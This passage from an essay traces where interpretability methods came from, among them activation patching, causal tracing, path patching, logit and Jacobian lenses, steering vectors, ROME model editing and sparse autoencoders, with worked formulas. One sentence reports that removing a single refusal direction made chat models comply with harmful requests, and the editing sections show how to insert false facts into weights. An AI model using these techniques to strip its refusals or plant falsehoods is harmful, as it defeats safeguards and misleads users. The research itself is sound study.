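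Elhage and colleagues cite a Distill article by Chelsea Voss and colleagues for the practice of reading weights. NLP also had a precedent, as Lakretz and colleagues had used an LSTM's weights in 2019 to explain how it protected a stored grammatical number. But the Distill connection already accounts for the practice, so the similarity doesn't make the LSTM study a source for it.

The treatment of attention was a larger departure. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models. In a convolutional network, each weight belongs to a fixed relative position, such as one pixel to the left. An attention head reads from positions that depend on the text, and other heads can change which positions those are. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by separating QK from OV and distinguishing three kinds of composition. They claimed little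 novelty for the mathematics and credited Yihe Dong and colleagues, who had studied what attention networks can express, with deriving the same expansion into paths. They saw their own contribution as using such mathematics to explain what particular models had learned.

They also acknowledged the influence of NLP. They said that they had followed the lead of earlier studies of attention heads and benefited from them. They displayed attention weighted by the length of the value vectors, and noted that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the same approach. They called patterns like "keep … in mind" "skip-trigrams", a term inspired by the "skip-gram" of Tomas Mikolov's work on word vectors.

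"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" referred readers to Rogers and colleagues' "fantastic review" for BERTology in general. Its reasons for not engaging more closely with probing included its focus on attention-only models, the decision not to study the residual stream directly, and a preference for mechanisms over "top-down" probing. The paper was therefore written with knowledge of this literature, and it built on the work on attention heads.

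The circuits researchers thought their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal. They wanted to explain end to end how a model produces its output, whereas the earlier studies had described attention patterns. They came close to this for very small models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would not meet a strict version of this standard. To explain why a model continues "ABABA" with "B", one would also have to show how it detects the repeating pair and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

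The same goal helped them add to the NLP argument over whether attention explains a model's output. In the "fork lamp" example, the induction head's attention map points to "lamp", the word it copies. But the map doesn't show that the head attended there because "fork" came before "lamp". That information arrived through the earlier head, whose map shows only that it attends to the previous token.

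## Is activation patching causal mediation analysis under another name?

When a researcher gives one component the value it takes on a different input, activation patching calculates the natural indirect effect from causal mediation analysis. But people now use the term more loosely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it, although the experiments given these names differ in ways that can change the result.

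### The same calculation, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The table compares this example with Vig and colleagues' experiment on gender stereotypes.

| Step | Patching example | Gender experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the source prompt and save one component's activation | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | "The man said that" |
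| 2. Run the destination prompt and score the output | "The Colosseum is in", scored by the probability of "Paris" | "The nurse said that", scored by the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" |
| 3. Run the destination prompt again with the saved activation in place | Score as before | Score as before |
| 4. Compare the scores from steps 2 and 3 | Subtract | Divide, then subtract 1 |

Let *m*(*x*, *a*) be the score when the model runs on prompt *x* with the component set to *a*, and let *A*(*x*) be the value the component takes on *x* if nobody interferes. With *s* for the source prompt and *d* for the destination,

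patching effect = *m*(*d*, *A*(*s*)) − *m*(*d*, *A*(*d*))

The second term is the ordinary run, because overwriting a component with its own value changes nothing. Pearl's natural indirect effect is *Y*(0, *Z*(1)) − *Y*(0, *Z*(0)). The two formulas are identical if we write *d* for 0, *s* for 1, *A* for *Z* and *m* for *Y*. Vig's version also divides by *m*(*d*, *A*(*d*)), which rescales the effect for each prompt but uses the same two runs.

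The source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give several source prompts for patching into "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt help locate where it represents the language. In either case, patching a component has no effect if its activations are the same on both prompts.

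Some researchers also use "patching" to mean replacing an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. This does not measure a natural indirect effect, since the component may never take that value on any real input.

### Which run receives the patch?

In Zhang and Nanda's example, patching copies an activation from a "clean" run, which gives the answer of interest, into a "corrupted" run that doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *denoising*. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the answer.

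These sound like two ways of measuring the same thing, but Pearl's definitions explain why they are not. Denoising measures the natural indirect effect. For noising, we swap *s* and *d*, and the loss is

*m*(*s*, *A*(*s*)) − *m*(*s*, *A*(*d*)) = total effect − natural direct effect

The two results agree only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear system.

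| How C works | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

The first row matches Pearl's example of a patient whose drug worked only in combination with aspirin. Heimersheim and Nanda expect this pattern when one attention head depends on another, and the pattern in the second row when heads are redundant. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction will miss some of these heads.

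### Adding noise to a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. This is the paper known as ROME, after its editing method. Instead of writing a second prompt, they damaged the first one by adding random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". They then restored one hidden state at a time to its undamaged value:

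indirect effect = *P*(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − *P*(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues called this causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

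Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts, replacing the subject with another instead of adding noise. Under noise, the effect of restoring groups of MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16. With replaced subjects, the peak was two to five times weaker, depending on how many layers they restored together.

One possible reason is that the two experiments measure different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks, so swapping them tests only how the model distinguishes between them, whereas noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark. Zhang and Nanda also suspected that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text and so disrupts its usual mechanisms. They did not dismiss the original result, though. On some arithmetic tasks, the replacement method gave the sharper peak.

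As a second kind of evidence, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single MLP to insert a false fact, and tried this at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which was roughly the location tracing had identified.

Peter Hase and colleagues challenged this link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared tracing and editing fact by fact, and found that the tracing results barely helped in choosing which layer to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had shown little effect. The averages in the two experiments can still match if middle layers are generally good places to edit, regardless of where a particular fact has its strongest tracing effect.

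These findings are compatible because tracing measures which states carry a fact in a damaged run, whereas an edit only has to write something that later layers will use. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information that came from another. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence for where a model stored the original fact.

### Probabilities and logits

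The score also affects which components seem important. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

They then rescale the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

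Suppose only these two tokens are possible, and LD is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. A patch that raises LD to −2 recovers half of the difference in LD. But it raises the probability of "Paris" only from 0.2 to 12 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the clean run, so it recovers about 13 per cent of the difference in probability. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda suspects that this is why Meng and colleagues had to restore several layers together to see a clear effect.

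Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If a corrupted run already gives "Paris" almost no probability, a head that lowers it further will hardly change the score, whereas the logit difference can keep falling because it has no lower bound.

### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for a whole circuit in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

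Their score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, so the model typically gave "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and the correct name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a reference case, reports only 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model. It probably applies a stricter test, such as requiring the correct name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

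Patching a head normally affects everything after it, so the result can't show whether the head influences the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which isolates the connection between a sender and a receiver. They took the patched activations from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
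2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's activation from the three-name sentence. Hold all other heads at their original values, but let the MLPs respond.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run. The receiver might be a later head's query, or the final hidden state.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one, and let everything after it respond.
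5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved.

Working backwards from the output, the researchers first found three heads that directly favoured "Mary". These *name movers* put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object and copied it. The researchers then looked at how the name movers avoided "John". They found that four earlier heads, the *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), changed the name movers' queries to reduce their attention to the repeated name.

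The S-inhibition heads passed on two kinds of information: which name was repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in activations from altered sentences. Reversing the position information moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Reversing the identity information lowered the difference only to 1.77.

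Some of the information about position came from heads that attended from the second "John" to the first. The rest came from induction heads, which attended to the token after the first "John". In the circuits programme's account, an induction head copies that token as a prediction. In this task, the induction heads helped mark the position of the repeated name, so their usual function did not fully predict their role.

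### Is the circuit complete?

The final circuit had 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it, except the MLPs, with average activations from three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

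Other tests went less well. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because heads that had done little before took over. This is like the second row of the table above, except that these *backup name movers* change their behaviour when the main heads are removed. The researchers added eight of them to the circuit but couldn't be sure they had found them all.

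They also proposed a stricter standard, that the circuit and the full model should still match after losing the same heads. For some sets of heads, the gap between them was as large as 3.09, nearly all of the original difference. On the first test, a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that worked against the right answer came closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit did. So a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well and still leave out much of what the model can use to produce it.

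Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the same heads by patching each one separately, without tracing paths, and found at most one of the three name movers. They also found different sets of heads when they added noise than when they replaced a name. With noise, a head that normally helps detect the repeated name appeared to hurt performance, and it largely stopped attending to that name. This supports their suspicion that adding noise breaks mechanisms it is meant to reveal.

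### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, a co-author of that study, and colleagues published ACDC, which automates the search. Mueller and colleagues describe it as a recursive use of the indirect effect. ACDC first finds the components with a large effect on the output, then those with a large effect on these components, and so on back towards the input. At each stage after the first, the score *m* is an activation inside the model instead of its final prediction.

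Cost was one of the NeurIPS reviewers' worries about mediation analysis, and it still applies here, since every patch needs its own run. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

*m*(*d*, *A*(*s*)) − *m*(*d*, *A*(*d*)) ≈ (*A*(*s*) − *A*(*d*)) · ∂*m*/∂*A*

For example, if a component changes from (1, 0) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Estimating the effect of every component takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that the gradient method needs about 30,000 times less computation. The method assumes that the score changes linearly with the component, and he found its estimates reasonable for the output of one head but poor for a whole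 hidden state.

If the replacement value is zero, the right-hand side becomes −*A* · ∂*m*/∂*A*. With the loss as the score, Michel and colleagues had already used this approximation in NLP in 2019, averaging its absolute value to rank heads for pruning. The match is poor evidence that Nanda's method came from theirs, because Nanda credits Chris Olah with suggesting gradients, and any first-order estimate of the effect of removing a component leads to this formula.

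### Who learned patching from whom?

There is much better evidence that activation patching itself came from NLP. Nanda's guide credited the technique to the ROME paper, so its readers were learning an NLP method only if Meng and colleagues had got it from NLP.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes its tracing as causal mediation analysis, cites Vig and colleagues for showing that this analysis suits language models, and presents its own method as an extension of their work and related studies. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. David Bau, who led the vision study *GAN Dissection*, also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the method reached the newer interpretability community through a group with backgrounds in both NLP and computer vision.

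In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives a fuller history than in the guide. He first came across activation patching in the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, and names Vig's study as the earliest example he has seen. He developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, soon after the ROME paper appeared, and says that paper heavily inspired him. The guide therefore credited the paper that had taught him the method, and that paper credited Vig. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda's abstract described patching as a standard technique and cited Vig and colleagues as its source.

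Wang and colleagues drew on and acknowledged both lines of research. They took the idea of a circuit from Olah's work on image networks, but used whole attention heads as its parts instead of features. Their notation follows Elhage and colleagues, and they tested for induction heads as Olsson and colleagues had done. However, they credit NLP for path patching, writing that it "generalizes the application of causal mediation analysis to language models" by Vig and colleagues. They also cite Michel and colleagues on redundant heads, and give the interpretability illusion in BERT as a reason for testing their explanation so thoroughly.

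Giulianelli and colleagues intervened inside a language model in 2018, before Vig and colleagues did, and Heimersheim and Nanda's list of related studies includes one by Paul Soulos and colleagues from 2019. Vig and colleagues contributed a general method that takes replacement values from paired inputs, and they defined exactly what the result measures. Their definitions came from research on cause and effect in medicine and statistics, not from NLP or vision.

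### Testing an algorithm

Vig and colleagues measured how much a component matters. Also in April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped activations to test what a component represents, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "dance" implies "move", but negation reverses this, so "not move" implies "not dance". A short algorithm can get such cases right by working out the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

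BERT got only 2.2 per cent of the negated examples right at first, but after further training on such examples it got 90 per cent of new ones right. Probes could then recover the relation between the words from its hidden states, but that didn't show that BERT used it. The researchers therefore swapped hidden states between examples, and on large subsets of the data BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicted.

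Geiger and colleagues called the swap an *interchange intervention*. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines its result as the model's output for one input when chosen variables are set to the values they would have for another input. This is *m*(*d*, *A*(*s*)), the same patched run as before. Geiger and colleagues discuss Vig's study as related work, so the two methods were not developed in complete isolation, but they appeared so close together that parallel development is more likely than one having come from the other.

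*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The network might first compute *x* + *y*, store the result somewhere, and then add *z*. To check whether a particular location stores *x* + *y*, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation there with its value for (4, 5, 6). If the location does store *x* + *y*, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

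| What the location holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| *x* only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The final sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

An ordinary patching score would show that the last three differ from the first. The interchange test also requires the output to be exactly 12, and to match the prediction for every other pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the share of correct predictions, called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

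The 2021 study applied this test to harder sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". A BERT model that answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. The study found no sign of this structure in an LSTM that answered 46 per cent correctly.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this test into a general theory. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network and interventions on the two always have matching results. That is, changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Most of the mathematics comes from earlier work on causality, including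 a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

Many of the methods in this history are special cases of the theory. Mediation analysis corresponds to an algorithm whose three variables form a chain from input to mediator to output. Path patching is a *recursive* interchange intervention, because the receiver gets a value from a run in which the researcher has already changed something else. Patching is therefore still linked to mediation under the theory, but it can also test more elaborate claims.

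It also allows for variables that don't correspond to individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such variables by rotating the hidden states and swapping only some of the rotated coordinates. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 3) for one input and (4, 2) for another, and the network stores a variable as their sum. To change the first input's sum from 4 to 6 while keeping the difference between the neurons at −2, we would set them to (2, 4). We couldn't get these values by copying either neuron's value from the second input.

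The researcher doesn't know the right rotation in advance, so a program learns the one that gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task using language models with random weights that could not do the task.

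In the extreme case where every input gives a different hidden state, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the hidden state, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and convert the result back into a state that makes the network give the desired answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

NLP researchers had a similar argument in 2020, when Pimentel and colleagues showed that an unrestricted probe could in principle learn as much about grammar from an untrained network as from BERT. Tiago Pimentel is also an author of the 2025 paper, which helps explain the resemblance. Swapping a state shows that it affects the output, which a probe can't do, but when the swap uses a learned map, researchers must again ask how much of the result comes from the map itself.

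The responses to the probing problem suggest ways to deal with this one. Researchers can limit the map's complexity, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes, or fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and compare the scores. They can also test the map on held-out inputs, though this won't catch a map that has learned the task in general. Researchers would still have to decide which maps are simple enough. Vig, Wang and their colleagues didn't have this problem in their head-by-head experiments because they copied activations directly, without fitting a map.

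## Where did lenses, steering vectors, model editing and sparse autoencoders come from?

Researchers proposed the logit lens, or something very close to it, three times in 2020, twice in NLP and once on an internet forum. Steering vectors come mainly from arithmetic on word vectors. The best-known form of model editing uses mathematics from work on image generators. Sparse autoencoders apply a technique from neuroscience to a problem that the circuits programme had described in image networks. NLP researchers had already used the same technique on word vectors years earlier.

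### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the final matrix *U*, which a model normally applies only to its last hidden state, and applies it to the hidden state *hₗ* after an earlier layer *l*:

lens(*hₗ*) = softmax(*U* norm(*hₗ*))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The method needs no additional training and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer *l*.

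A blogger known as nostalgebraist described the method in the forum post *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the 48-layer version of GPT-2. For the text "GPT-3, an", early guesses at the next word included "enormous" and "massive". The guesses usually became more sensible from layer to layer and often settled well before the last layer. After the first layer, they almost never resembled the input token.

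The lens would fail if each layer rotated its vectors before doing anything else. That would preserve all the information but make *U* useless until the end. The post suggests that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere, but a commenter later pointed out that an NLP paper had come out a few months earlier with essentially the same technique. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, fed each of BERT's hidden states into its output layer. In most of the models they tried, this recovered more than 80 per cent of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. They offered it as an alternative to probing, because a method without a trained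 probe avoids Hewitt and Liang's worry about what the probe itself has learned.

BERT's middle layers thus reproduced the input, while GPT-2's predicted the next word. This is probably because BERT is trained to output the token at the current position, which it could see in these experiments, while GPT-2 is trained to output the one after it.

The third version came in December. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wanted to know what MLPs do, since most earlier work had looked at attention. Leaving out constants, they wrote an MLP as

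MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ ReLU(*x* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

Each neuron has a key, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the residual stream. Geva et al. (2021) showed graduate students the 25 pieces of text that most activated each of 160 keys, and the students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until".

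Geva and colleagues then multiplied the values by the output matrix to see which tokens scored highest for each one. From layer 11 of 16 upwards, a value's top token matched the next word in its key's strongest example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. They also multiplied the residual stream by the output matrix and found that, about a third of the time, it already gave the model's final prediction in the bottom few layers.

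They cite neither the forum post nor Kao's paper, so this looks like independent reinvention. They took the idea of a key-value memory from earlier neural networks with explicit memories, and they cite precedents in both NLP and vision for collecting the examples that most activate a unit.

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) added a control. Annotators looked for concepts among the 30 tokens that each value favoured most, without knowing what they might find. In GPT-2, 37 per cent of these tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, such as drinks or units of measurement, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors of similar size. In a second model the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. The values therefore had real structure, but people also found concepts in the random vectors,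 as they had with random directions in BERT. The paper cites Elhage and colleagues for the view of the hidden state as a stream of information, so the two communities' ideas were already mixing by 2022.

Two later versions address the lens's weakness in early layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) trained an affine probe, a linear map plus a constant, for each layer of a frozen model. This reintroduces the trained probe that Kao and colleagues were glad to avoid. The method also resembles Alain and Bengio's for image networks, because both predict a network's own output from its intermediate layers.

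Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained probe with an average of gradients:

*Jₗ* = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]
lens(*hₗ*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jₗ hₗ*))

The average runs over a thousand texts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. Suppose later layers turn the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1) on average. The logit lens decodes (1, 0) directly and may return an unrelated token, whereas the Jacobian lens first converts it to (0, 1). When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen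 3.6 27B.

The paper presents the new lens as a refinement of the logit lens. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify the logit lens as a kind of probe whose design follows the model's own processing. They also note the familiar criticism that it gives a largely incomplete causal explanation. A token can appear in the lens without later layers using it.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes what a model writes by shifting its hidden states. The simplest recipe takes two contrasting prompts, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model processes a third prompt:

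*h′* = *h* + *c*(*h₊* − *h₋*)

The number *c* sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used "Love" and "Hate" as the contrasting prompts. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with a declaration of love.

They also tested a "weddings" vector on GPT-2 XL. When they added it at layer 6, more than 90 per cent of the model's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. But steering can make text less fluent. On the OPT model, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

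The arithmetic behind steering vectors goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Turner and colleagues cite this result as a precedent, though Saphra and Wiegreffe trace such methods to earlier research on word meaning that used other kinds of vectors.

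Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from an NLP paper. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a vector *z* that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. They kept the model frozen and used gradient descent to maximise

Σₜ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁* … *xₜ₋₁*, *z*)

where *xₜ* is the sentence's *t*-th token. When they added *z* in the middle of the network, GPT-2 reproduced sentences almost perfectly. Adding it to the starting vectors gave a BLEU score of only 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

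They then averaged these vectors over 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews and over 100 negative ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant." At one and a half times the difference, the model kept repeating "bitter taste". Their method has to search for a new *z* for every sentence, whereas Turner's needs only one run on each of two prompts.

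Both papers cite plug-and-play language models, a 2019 method that uses a classifier's gradient to shift a model's activations towards, for example, positive sentiment. Giulianelli and colleagues had done almost the same with a probe in 2018. Turner and colleagues don't mention that study in their review of related work, so it is an earlier example of the idea but not a documented source.

Turner and colleagues credit vision research as much as NLP. They cite studies from 2016 in which adding a direction to an image generator's internal vector made a face smile. But NLP inspired some of the vision work. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues added and subtracted the vectors from which a model generated faces, and explained that Mikolov's word analogies had led them to try it. Radford later led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

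Concept activation vectors are another possible source in vision. Been Kim and colleagues at Google published the method in 2018. They trained a linear classifier to separate an image network's activations for, say, striped images from its activations for random ones. The direction *v* that separates them stands for "striped", and the network's sensitivity to stripes when it recognises a zebra is

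*S* = *v* · ∂(zebra score)/∂*h*

This measures how a small step along *v* would change the score, so it resembles steering. But Turner and colleagues don't name it among their predecessors, and the direction is just a probe's weight vector, which NLP researchers also had. We therefore can't tell from the resemblance alone which field the direction came from.

Steering is also similar to mean projection, except that it adds a difference between averages instead of removing one. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did both with a single direction for refusal in chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

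### Model editing

Model editing changes a fact in a model's weights without retraining it. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes the second matrix *W* of a single MLP. It treats *W* as a memory in which each input vector, or key, retrieves an output vector, or value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, we need a key *k* for "Space Needle" and a new value *v* that leads the model to say "Paris". The researchers got *k* by averaging the MLP's activations at the subject's last token over several texts, and found *v* by gradient descent. The new matrix is

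*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* records which keys the MLP commonly receives. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, so it reacts to only one direction in the input.

Take a small example in which *W* leaves every vector unchanged, *k* is (1, 1) and the new value should be (1, 3). Suppose keys vary four times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), and the formula gives

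*W′* = [1, 0; 0.4, 2.6]

with rows separated by a semicolon. *W′k* is (1, 3), as required. The common key (1, 0) now gives (1, 0.4), a change of 0.4, while the rarer key (0, 1) changes by 1.6. The formula makes the edit mostly where it will disturb the fewest other memories.

On a test with false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in about 96 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, it still gave the right answer a higher probability in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Mueller and colleagues treat editing as a different goal from explanation, with its own tests. Retraining every weight might insert a fact even more reliably, but it could also change much else in the model.

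The equation comes from earlier work in computer vision, which Meng and colleagues cite. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), David Bau and colleagues treated a layer of an image generator as a memory of this kind and changed one of its associations. A user could make the generator put hats on horses, for example. They too wanted to store one new pair while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Because their network was convolutional, they solved the problem by step-by-step optimisation, while Meng and colleagues derived an exact formula for an MLP. Bau is an author of both papers.

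The idea of using a matrix as a memory is much older. Meng and colleagues credit it to Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, who each described such memories in 1972.

ROME's problem and setting came from NLP. Nicola De Cao and colleagues had already trained a network to edit facts in language models in 2021, and Damai Dai and colleagues had looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with both. They also drew on Geva and colleagues' account of MLPs as key-value memories, in which each neuron is a separate memory with its own key and value. In ROME, the key is instead the pattern of activity across all the neurons, and one matrix holds all the memories.

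### Superposition

The motivation for sparse autoencoders is superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. This idea comes from Olah and colleagues' work on image networks.

Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can give them directions at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, the hidden state is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the original features exactly. If the first two features are active together, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is too low for both active features. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

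The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. nostalgebraist made this point in the comments on the logit lens post in 2020, and wondered whether there were standard techniques for finding such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store sparse features and showed that the networks arranged the features in nearly perpendicular directions.

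But the word "superposition" had an earlier use in NLP. In a 2018 paper, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a "linear superposition" of vectors for its meanings, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. They used sparse coding to recover the meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges this work as an earlier discussion of the idea, although superposition entered the circuits programme through Olah and colleagues' work on image networks.

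### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It has an encoder, which turns a hidden state *h* into a long list *f* of mostly zero feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from them:

*f* = ReLU(*A*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)
*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

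*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed state and the second penalises activity, so a larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The columns of *D* need a fixed length because training could otherwise make the activations tiny and the columns huge, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

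The idea behind sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns that they could use to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, with only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found resembled edges at particular places and angles, much like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as built directly on decades of this research. The research was about animal vision, so we credit it to neither of the two fields we are comparing.

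NLP researchers applied the idea to word vectors. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues replaced each word vector *x* with a longer, sparser list *a* by minimising

‖*x* − *Da*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*aⱼ*|

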